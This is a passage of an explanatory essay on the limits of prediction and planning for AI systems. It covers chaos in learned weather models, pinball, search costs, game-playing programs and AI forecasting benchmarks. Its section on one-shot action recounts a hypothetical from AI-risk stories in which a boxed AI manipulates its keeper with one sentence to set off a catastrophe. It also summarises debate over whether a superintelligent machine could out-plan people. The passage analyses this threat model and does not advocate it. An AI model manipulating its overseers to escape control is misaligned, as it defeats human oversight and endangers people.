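GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for finding the limit. If the butterfly effect is what makes the weather unpredictable, a model that doesn't reproduce it will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the butterfly effect. When they made tiny changes to the starting state, the differences grew only slowly. In their 2026 study, they compared six learned models, including GraphCast, with a physics-based one, using starting differences a thousandth the size of normal uncertainty. Some learned models showed no fast early growth. In others, the fast growth came from numerical noise, and in some cases it vanished when the researchers ran the same model on a different type of processor. They examined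 only one starting date in detail, though their simulations covered the whole globe.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer models that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. In these models, errors spread correctly from small scales to large ones, but very small errors still lacked the rapid early growth they should have.

These models are still chaotic. In GraphCast, small differences in the starting conditions shrink at first, then double about once a day. But they double at the same rate however small they are, as in the formula at the start of this section, so each halving of the starting error would add another day to the forecast, with no limit.

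Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace this to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested the idea on a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that learned only from widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables behaved like the weather models. Networks trained on everything reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours, showed a similar trade-off. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, and forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Some of that loss may be ordinary compounding error, since the 1-hour version feeds its output back in 24 times as often.

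The researchers' explanation is that the networks learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without tracking each small motion and the errors it brings. A JEPA is based on similar reasoning, since it can predict a ball's path better by ignoring the leaves behind it. The explanation also means that a model can be excellent at forecasting and still be a misleading guide to how far ahead anyone could forecast.

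### Is there a low ceiling on long-range skill?

Pinball and weather have become standard examples in a dispute about machines far more capable than people. If nobody can predict a chaotic system beyond some horizon, even a very intelligent machine may have little long-term advantage over people.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that extra skill helps less the further ahead one tries to predict. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules a few days ahead, but further out every forecast approaches the historical average, which anyone can look up. They expect the same in business and politics, where many people interact and each is hard to predict. If they are right, an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive, and people with good short-term AI tools could compete with a machine that makes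 its own long-term plans.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman say the chief executives and mayors should have scored highest if intelligence mattered most for long-range decisions.

Heninger accepts part of this. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), he distinguishes games by how much better than people a player could be. People play noughts and crosses perfectly. In chess, machines have shown that people were far from the best possible play. In pinball, he argues, planning beyond a few bounces is impossible for any player. But he doubts the Swedish evidence, because companies may accept a less intelligent leader who has more charisma. He also thinks people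 with narrow AI tools probably could not keep up with a much more intelligent machine, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises a related argument by Neil Lawrence and Monica Anderson. They argue that the number of possibilities grows so fast with the prediction horizon that an agent needs exponentially more resources to evaluate them. The pinball table has a similar problem with measurement, since each extra bounce requires five times the precision. Even with good enough measurements, an agent may be unable to compute the consequences.

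Weather fits Barak and Edelman's first claim well. A machine that forecast perfectly up to the limit of predictability would gain perhaps a week over today's models, and however intelligent it was, it could not predict whether it would rain on a given afternoon three months ahead. Their conclusion about chief executives needs much more support than this, because a company can change its plans every week, whereas a weather forecast is judged as it was issued.

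### How far below the ceiling are people?

Sotala replies that even if prediction has a limit, people may be far from it. He points out that the best forecasters of political events were more accurate 300 days ahead than others were 100 days ahead.

On a pinball table, someone who can place the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, while the limit at atomic precision is nearly 12. Heninger grants that a superintelligent machine with better cameras and better-made parts might out-predict people at eight bounces. Seeing six times as far ahead as a person would be a large advantage in a task that depends on the eighth bounce, but no help in one that depends on the fifteenth, which is beyond the atomic limit.

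A machine's advantage in predicting weather depends on whether the people it is compared with have tools. With satellite data and a good model, it can forecast next week's weather far better than a person looking at the sky, but a person with a phone can get nearly the same forecast. Barak and Edelman intend the comparison to be with people who have tools, so the most a machine could add is the gap between the roughly 9 or 10 days that forecasts now reach and the true limit, whatever that is.

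Other critics of Heninger's argument object that an AI could do better than people without perfect foresight. A machine that thought a hundred times as fast as people, or worked as millions of coordinated copies, would have a great advantage without predicting anything chaotic. It would also look for plans that didn't depend on unpredictable events.

Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where it bounces unpredictably. Heninger describes this strategy, but he also claims that an agent can't perform consistently well if it can't predict what will happen. Good players are a counterexample, because they can't predict the ball's path among the discs any better than he says, yet they keep it in play far longer than beginners can. The 12-bounce limit on prediction therefore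 doesn't set any particular limit on the score.

### Correcting instead of predicting

The players succeed partly because they can touch the ball again. Each new measurement replaces the accumulated error with a smaller one, as in replanning.

Suppose that a camera can locate the pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and that the player is allowed to nudge the ball between bounces. At 1 metre per second, the ball crosses the 5 cm gap in 50 milliseconds. A machine with a latency of 20 milliseconds, like Sony's Ace, can respond before the next bounce, when the error has grown no larger than about

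$$5 \times 0.1 = 0.5 \text{ millimetres}$$

A person who takes 200 milliseconds acts four bounces late, by which time the error is at least

$$5^4 \times 0.1 = 62.5 \text{ millimetres}$$

and the ball could be almost anywhere. The machine could carry on indefinitely with an ordinary camera, whereas without corrections even atomic precision gives out after 12 bounces. In a chaotic system, a modest advantage in reaction time can therefore be worth more than an enormous advantage in measurement. Engineers rely on the same principle when they hold the hot, unstable plasma of a fusion experiment in place with fast magnetic controls.

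Chaos helps a controller in one respect, because a small push can have a large effect. But each push has to come at the right time and in the right direction, and the controller has to keep pushing. Heninger notes that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require adjusting their actions daily as new errors grew. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane, so this kind of control over the weather is mostly hypothetical.

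People can adjust their own plans. *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen, 2021) presents a mathematical model of a decision-maker who adapts to a changing environment. In the model, accurate short-run forecasts can partly replace long-run ones if the decision-maker can adjust over time. Short-run predictability can be much more important than long-run predictability, even when adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to think about what they are likely to know by the time they have to decide.

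A farmer who decides each morning whether to irrigate can make the right decision all summer with forecasts that cover only the next few days. But when the same farmer chooses which crop to sow in spring, the choice is fixed until harvest. The pinball calculation has a similar exception, since fast reactions don't help a player who may touch the ball only once, at launch.

This weakens the case for a low ceiling where an agent can keep intervening, but the case remains strong where the agent gets only one chance. Heninger gives an extreme example of a single chance, drawn from some stories about dangerous AI. A machine locked in a box says one carefully chosen sentence to its keeper, which changes the keeper's tone of voice in a later conversation and starts a chain of events that ends in catastrophe. The machine would have to predict every link correctly, with no chance to repair a mistake,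 and chaos makes that about as feasible as predicting the twentieth bounce. The problem would be much easier if the machine could send more messages along the way.

### Averages that outlast the details

Agents can also aim for predictions that stay reliable despite chaos. Nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 20 bounces, but someone who launches a thousand balls can learn what share stay among the discs for at least three bounces. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but they can predict confidently that July will be warmer than January.

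Such averages are enough for many decisions. An insurer needs to know only roughly how many houses will flood, not which ones. The ambulance crew from earlier could choose the better road knowing only that the crossing was closed 70% of the time. If a machine estimated thousands of such probabilities more accurately than people do, it could make better decisions overall, even if it couldn't predict any single event.

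But knowing an average isn't enough to decide when to act. A town that knows it will average one severe flood per century can build a higher wall, but it still needs a short-range forecast to decide whether to evacuate tonight. Averages can also change. If someone tilts the pinball machine, the record of a thousand earlier launches becomes a poor guide to where the next ball will land. A warming climate similarly makes a century of weather records less reliable for predicting future weather.

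## How much computing does looking ahead require?

Chaos limits what anyone can predict from imperfect measurements, but prediction takes computing time even in a perfectly predictable world. An agent that looks ahead has to describe the present state, predict how an action would change it, and repeat that prediction for every sequence of actions it compares.

The robot arm that ran V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action. In that time, the encoder described the scene, and a network with about 300 million adjustable numbers predicted the result of each movement the planner tried. The planner tried 800 movements in each of 10 rounds, so the network made 8,000 predictions, at an average of about 2 milliseconds each. Assran and colleagues ran it on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card sold mainly to gamers. The much slower planner based on Cosmos made only 800 predictions per action on the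 same card, but each took about 300 milliseconds, or about 150 times as long, because it involved generating video.

A detailed state can have too many possible values for any computer to store the best action for each one. If a room contains 20 objects and each could be in any of 100 places, there are $100^{20} = 10^{40}$ possible arrangements. An agent therefore has to work out what to do from its current state.

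### Ten steps ahead in three years

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, found a way to do this without going through all the possible states. The agent needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. It tries each of its $k$ actions $C$ times from the present state, does the same from every state that results, and continues to a depth of $H$ steps. It then works backwards through this tree. The value of a state $s$ with $h$ steps to go is

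$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \left\{ R(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \right\}$$

For each action $a$, the agent averages the values of the $C$ sampled next states $s_i$, multiplies the average by the discount factor $\gamma$, and adds the immediate reward $R$. It keeps the highest total.

The amount of work doesn't depend on how many states the world has. A small sample can miss almost all the possible outcomes of an action and still give a good estimate of their average value, which is all the agent needs. But the work grows very quickly with depth, because each state leads to $kC$ more. With 5 actions, 10 samples of each and 10 steps, the agent needs

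$$(5 \times 10)^{10} \approx 10^{17} \text{ predictions}$$

That takes three years at a billion predictions a second, and about 6 million years at V-JEPA 2-AC's speed of 500 a second.

Ten samples per action is also far too few for a guarantee. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent must come within 10% of the largest possible value, the theorem's formulas give 79 steps and about 57 billion samples of every action.

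Kearns and colleagues also proved that no algorithm relying only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. Their example works like a combination lock with $H$ switches, each of which can go left or right. Only one combination earns a reward, and the simulator's output reveals nothing about which one until the last switch is set. A planner must therefore make on the order of $2^H$ calls to the simulator, which is about a thousand for 10 switches and $10^{15}$ for 50. Everyday tasks usually provide feedback earlier. For example, a driver can tell halfway through a journey whether the hospital is getting closer.

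### Shrinking the search

An agent that has learned something about which situations and actions are good can skip most of the tree. The table applies some ways of reducing the computation to the same example.

| Search | Predictions | At a billion a second | At 500 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 10 steps | $50^{10} \approx 10^{17}$ | 3 years | 6 million years |
| A policy keeps 2 of the 5 actions | $20^{10} \approx 10^{13}$ | 3 hours | 650 years |
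| A value estimate replaces everything after step 3 | $50^3 = 125{,}000$ | 0.1 ms | 4 minutes |
| Both | $20^3 = 8{,}000$ | 0.008 ms | 16 seconds |
| Each action covers 5 steps | $50^2 = 2{,}500$ | 0.0025 ms | 5 seconds |

Kearns and colleagues mention using the value estimate in place of the zeros at the ends of the tree. MuZero combines this estimate with a learned policy, which let it play Go well with only 800 simulations per move. The last row is for *abstract actions*, such as "drive to the station", and applies only if the model can predict the result of each in a single step.

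Every method in the table after the first has a drawback. If the value estimate is bad, the planner misjudges everything beyond the third step. A policy can discard the best action before the search has tried it, and a planner that decides only once every five steps will miss a plan that requires a turn after two steps.

These losses can be small compared with the gain. Many world models predict the result of five small movements at a time, but the usual planner picks each of the five independently at random, so they partly cancel out. Only 20% of the variation in its first guesses is in where the five movements lead overall, compared with 79% for recorded movements. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had the planner make one decision for every five movements. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, this reduced the search from 50 numbers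 to 10.

The models and the number of candidate plans stayed the same, but failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. Yin and colleagues infer that the search, not the world models, caused at least 55% of the original failures, though the figure could be as low as 38% given the sample size. Many comparisons of world models could be misleading, because a poor planner can make a good model look bad. The change made results worse in one case, with a planner that carries out a single random plan instead of an average of good ones. With that planner, 35% of the longer movements on Push-T went outside the range of the training data.

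*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a learned policy in a similar way. The policy proposes one plan, and the system then searches for better ones nearby. On four simulated tasks, the full system succeeded 96.3% of the time. Success fell to 68.2% when the search ran without the policy's proposal, but only to 93.8% when the system used the proposal without searching, which also halved planning time. On these tasks, the policy therefore achieved most of the full system's success without search.

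Cutting the number of predictions doesn't cut the time by the same factor. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that a learned planner makes a thousandth as many rollouts as an ordinary sampling search but runs only 13 times as fast, because a graphics chip can evaluate many sampled plans at once. When 50 planners shared the chip, the learned planner was 67 times as fast.

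### What the hardness results rule out

The calculation so far assumes the agent sees the whole state. If it doesn't, a plan has to specify what to do after every possible series of observations. Suppose the pedestrian can wait or walk, and after each decision either sees a bicycle wheel behind the van or doesn't. A plan with five decisions covers $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ situations. With two choices in each, there are $2^{31}$, or about 2 billion, plans. With ten decisions there are 1,023 situations and about $10^{308}$ plans.

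In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best plan for a finite number of steps ahead is *PSPACE-complete* when the agent can see only part of the state. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a *polynomial* amount of memory, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. When the agent can see the whole state, a computer can find the best plan in time that is polynomial in the number of states.

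The theorem is about finding the best plan in the hardest cases, so it doesn't rule out finding good plans quickly in ordinary ones. Finding the shortest round trip through many cities is also hard in this sense, but for ordinary distances a fast method always finds a trip at most 50% longer than the shortest. Approximation doesn't always help, though. With the combination lock, even a plan that gets close to the best result is hard to find. Polynomial-time calculations can also take a long time. If a calculation's running time grows as the fourth power of its size, one that takes 100 minutes will take about two years when it is ten times as large.

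An agent can also consider fewer plans. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, studied how to choose a near-best strategy from a restricted class, such as strategies with limited memory, when the state is partly hidden. In a crude version, an agent could simulate each of 1,000 strategies 100 times for 10 steps, which would take a million predictions. Doubling the number of steps would only double the number of predictions. Ace's training was roughly this kind of search, over all the strategies its network could represent. But the best strategy in the class may still be a bad one.

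Some other claims about hardness have recently lost their support because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of true-or-false variables, $n$. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another. Aaronson (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$, only a little below exponential.

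This makes no practical difference to planning so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one. The refutation also leaves open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. PSPACE-completeness doesn't depend on the hypothesis, and neither does the result about the combination lock, which only counts calls to the simulator.

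### An agent smaller than its world

Even with unlimited time, an agent inside the world could not hold a complete model of it. Suppose the agent's memory has $n$ bits and the world consists of that memory plus one more bit. The world then has $2^{n+1}$ possible states and the memory only $2^n$, so the agent cannot distinguish all of the world's states. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argues that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent, so the agent's model of itself would need to be as big as the agent.

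That argument matters mainly when an agent can't cover nearly everything. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton propose that this is usually the case, an idea they call the *big world hypothesis*. In a talk summarised by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, Javed argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. He recommends algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning. For example, a courier with a poor memory could learn the streets of today's district and forget yesterday's.

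*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea formal by treating the agent as a computation that runs inside its environment. One of its examples of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent could easily store the rule, which fits in a few lines, but the state is much harder to store. Predicting one cell one step ahead requires knowing 9 cells, two steps ahead 25, and $t$ steps ahead $(2t+1)^2$, which is 40,401 cells for 100 steps.

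Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But they measure success by how well an agent keeps learning to predict its own increasingly complex behaviour, which favours continual learning from the start.

Bigger computers help only if the world doesn't grow more complex just as fast. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) distinguishes "small" worlds, where the agent's resources outgrow the complexity and its losses shrink towards zero, from "big" ones, where learning can get harder even as the agent's memory grows. The programmer geohot (2023) argues that the real world is big because it contains other computers. A Go board is too small to contain a Go-playing machine, but a model of the stock market has to include all the machines that trade on it. On this view, a trader could dominate the market only with more computing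 power than everyone else combined. That may be true, but a trader needs only a small advantage in one part of the market to make a profit.

A small agent can still do well. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh cite a 2022 theorem by Dong and colleagues that gives a maximum for how far an agent with limited resources can fall behind the best agent with unlimited resources. That maximum depends on the limited agent's size and the environment's complexity.

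### When there is no shortcut

For some systems, a formula gives a future state directly. An astronomer can calculate where an isolated planet will be in a thousand years without working through the days in between. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut, a property called *computational irreducibility*. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) defined this property precisely. They proved that if a system meets their definition, no method can compute its $n$th state faster than simulating the steps.

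Irreducibility is a separate obstacle from chaos, because predicting an irreducible system would take just as many steps even if the agent knew the starting state exactly. The agent can't expect a cleverer formula to reduce the number of steps, but it can still forecast if its computer gets through them faster than the world does, as computers do with the weather.

The proof concerns exact states, which a planner seldom needs. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram describes "pockets of reducibility" within irreducible systems and suggests that the concepts a neural network learns correspond to such pockets. Fast-JEPA may be a small example. It predicts where a whole plan will end without predicting the steps on the way. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues made it predict every step, planning took nearly twice as long and succeeded no more often.

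### How long a decision takes

The fastest of these planners now take a small fraction of a second. *Zhengrong* (2026) reports an average of 77.5 milliseconds for a complete search of 300 candidate plans over 30 rounds, while LeWorldModel takes about 550 milliseconds on the same data-centre chip, an A100. At the slow end, *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) describes a language-model agent that predicts the results of several actions before each step. The last column of the table shows how far a car at 50 km/h would travel during one decision, although none of these systems drives a car.

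| Planner | Hardware | Time per decision | Car travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-JEPA | One RTX PRO 6000 | 10.9 ms | 15 cm |
| Zhengrong | One A100 | 77.5 ms | 1.1 m |
| LeWorldModel | One A100 | 550 ms | 7.6 m |
| Language-model agent | Two A40s | 6.7 s | 93 m |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | One RTX 4090 | 16 s | 220 m |
| Cosmos | One RTX 4090 | 4 min | 3.3 km |

The times depend on the chip and the settings as well as the method. Fast-LeWM, a quicker version of LeWorldModel, took 92 milliseconds in the *Zhengrong* tests and 390 in the *Fast-JEPA* tests. The times in the top three rows come from simple simulated tasks. Fast-JEPA describes a scene with 192 numbers, which would probably leave out most of what is on a busy street.

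Only the first two planners could finish in the 137 milliseconds that a fast table tennis ball takes to cross the table, and Zhengrong's would take more than half of that time. An ambulance crew has longer, but if it waited 16 seconds at the junction for V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, it would lose almost three quarters of the time the better route saves. A text-based household task doesn't change while the agent thinks, so the language-model agent can be slow. It took 13 times as long per step as an agent that didn't look ahead, but it succeeded 65.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the other agent.

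Generating video in real time is still too slow for planning. A generator like Genie 3 takes two seconds to show the next two seconds, by which time they have already happened. If a car had a tenth of a second to compare 100 possible manoeuvres over that period, it would need 100 copies of the generator running in parallel, each 20 times faster than real time.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much such delays reduce success by changing their four tasks so that the world moved while the planner was working. Targets drifted or jumped, and a doorway slid along a wall. LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 82% on the original tasks to 2% on the moving ones, while Fast-JEPA's fell from 96.5% to 74%.

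Those two planners differ in more than speed, so two versions of another system, INTACT, provide a closer comparison. On the original, static tasks, the version with extra search did slightly better than the plain one (96.3% to 95.6%). On the moving tasks, it succeeded less often (35% against 56%) and took 115 milliseconds per plan instead of 25.

Fast-JEPA had an advantage beyond speed. When the researchers gave every planner the same fixed delay, from zero to 800 milliseconds, it still did best on three of the four tasks at every setting. But its success at reaching a switched target or moving a cube fell sharply as the delay grew.

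## Can an AI system anticipate what people will do?

The targets and doorways in those tests would have moved the same way whatever the planner did. People are harder to predict. Whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb depends on what she wants and what she thinks the driver will do. A model can only infer these from her behaviour, which often has several possible explanations. If she stops at the kerb, she may be waiting for a gap in the traffic or for a friend.

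People also learn, so a model that predicted them well last month may be wrong today. They can also respond to the prediction. If a traffic app forecasts a jam on a bridge, so many drivers may take another route that the jam never forms.

### A game where better prediction stops helping

Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and the other wins it by guessing which. If the hider uses the left hand 60% of the time, a guesser who notices can say "left" every time and win 60% of the rounds. But once the hider notices this, she can switch to the right hand and the guesser will win nothing. A more cautious guesser might say "left" only 75% of the time. That wins

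$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 55\%$$

of the rounds while the hider keeps her old habit, but only 25% if she switches to always using her right hand.

The hider can make herself unpredictable by choosing a hand at random. Every guesser then wins half the rounds on average, even one with a perfect model of how she chooses. If the guesser also chooses at random, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a *Nash equilibrium*.

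The best probabilities aren't always equal. Suppose the guesser wins £1 for finding the coin in the left hand and £2 for finding it in the right. If the hider uses her left hand with probability $p$, he earns an average of $p$ pounds by saying "left" and $2(1-p)$ by saying "right". She loses least when these are equal, at $p = 2/3$, and he then earns an average of about 67p a round whatever he says. If she used each hand half the time, he could average £1 a round by always saying "right".

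But random play doesn't exploit a weak opponent. Someone who guesses at random wins only half the rounds against the hider who favours her left hand, when he could win 60%. An agent therefore has to decide how much safety to give up in order to exploit what it has learned about its opponent.

### Winning without a model of the opponent

In poker, a bet gives information about a player's cards, but how much depends on how often that player bluffs. Suppose she has a strong hand 30% of the time and always bets with it. If she also bets on 20% of her weak hands, the probability that a bet means a strong hand is

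$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = 68\%$$

If she starts betting on 60% of her weak hands, it drops to 42%. An opponent who hasn't noticed the change will fold too often.

Poker programs have beaten leading professionals since 2017, when Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four of them over 120,000 hands. Libratus calculated a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, which limits how much any opponent can win, and didn't rely on studying the professionals' habits.

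Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the most successful methods of this kind work only when little is hidden. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash had reached the top three on the largest online Stratego platform, but the best human players were still better.

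Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, has since overtaken them. Over three weeks, it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more titles than any other player. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. He earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

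Ataraxos uses a *belief network* to generate plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces from what it has seen so far. It tries its candidate moves on a sample of these arrangements, using its own policy to play both sides for up to 40 moves. It then raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

The belief network learned entirely from games Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates what the hidden pieces would be if another copy of Ataraxos had arranged them. Sokota and colleagues made some allowance for people by randomly disabling parts of the network during training, which helps it cope with unfamiliar positions. But the program had no model of Niemeijer in particular. Its victory is strong evidence that a machine can beat an expert without being especially good at predicting that expert,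 and we can infer little from it about whether the machine understands people.

The same approach works in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game that gives players less time to think and hides most of the map from them. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy by having it play against itself for seven days on four graphics chips. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

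Sokota and colleagues expect such methods to be practical for many problems that have a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos needed 163 million practice games, which was feasible because Stratego has only a few pages of rules and can be simulated quickly, but nobody has a fast, accurate simulator for a trade negotiation or a war.

### Cooperation needs a model of people

A Nash equilibrium gives this kind of protection only when two players compete and one's gain is the other's loss. With more players, or when players can gain by cooperating, an agent also needs to know which equilibrium the others are playing. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so a driver who had practised only in Britain would be dangerous in France.

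In Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, the players negotiate alliances in private and then all move at once, so to do well they need to predict who will keep a promise. Programs that learn only by playing copies of themselves can develop habits that make no sense to people.

Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta dealt with this by penalising their program for straying too far from the way people play. It ranked first in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, using a version of Diplomacy without messages. Cicero, a related system that Meta presented in 2022, could also negotiate. It used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to match. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Its opponents varied in skill, so the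 result is less impressive than beating a champion. But Cicero is better evidence than Ataraxos that a machine can anticipate people, because it had to predict them to do well.

### What one person will choose

Psychology experiments test more directly whether AI can predict individual choices. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, and trained a large language model to predict each choice. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly picks one of two slot machines without knowing which pays better.

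The researchers tested Centaur on people it had not learned from. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. These are geometric averages, so confident mistakes lower them sharply. Centaur still predicted choices better than those models when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option.

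Critics object mainly to the researchers calling Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models only behaviour, because it proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

Neither objection makes the predictions less accurate, and an agent that only has to predict which slot machine someone will pick may not need an explanation. The missing mechanism matters more when conditions change. The language models trained on Manhattan taxi routes also predicted well until a detour forced them off familiar streets. People in these experiments choose from a short list of options and usually have no reason to mislead anyone, but a car buyer has a strong reason to mislead the dealer's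 software if he knows it is estimating the most he will pay.

### How to score a forecast

Elections, wars and interest rates depend on what many people do. Researchers test predictions of such events by asking forecasters for probabilities, which they usually grade with the *Brier score*. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

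The score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. If 5% of families in a city will be evicted, giving every family a probability of 5% earns an average of

$$0.05 \times 0.95^2 + 0.95 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0475$$

This looks excellent, but the forecast doesn't distinguish one family from another.

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the main public test of AI forecasters. It uses only questions nobody can answer yet, so a language model can't have learned the answers in training. Half are *dataset questions*, which it generates automatically from records such as share prices. The rest are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from similar forecasting platforms.

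To allow for difficulty, the benchmark compares each market forecast with the market's own price. According to Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, it subtracts the price's Brier score from the forecaster's and converts the average difference $d$ into an index:

$$100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the average Brier score of the market prices, about 0.077 in August 2026. The human benchmark is a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so $d$ is −0.0173 and the index is 75.6.

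### Machines have caught up with the best forecasters

When *ForecastBench* first appeared, superforecasters were clearly ahead. The best AI system in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 to the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, asks several models for forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* cautions that the differences could easily be due to chance, so they suggest a tie more than an AI lead.

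The comparison is also indirect because the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and the newest systems answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the forecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating normally make their forecasts more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

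Another problem is that the forecasters can see the market price, which already combines many people's predictions. Dominus calculated what someone would score by simply repeating the price:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Anyone repeating the price they saw | 70.9 |
| The benchmark's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
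| The same models, without the price | 51.5 |

Always answering 50% would score 50, so the forecasts from the benchmark's own models contained very little information that wasn't already in the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. Only Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of beating it, and their advantage was no longer clear after Dominus adjusted for the number of entries. About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

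Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer contest, in which people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professionals, chosen for their past accuracy, with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the professionals gave to it}}$$

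A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it 49%. The scores in the table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
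| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

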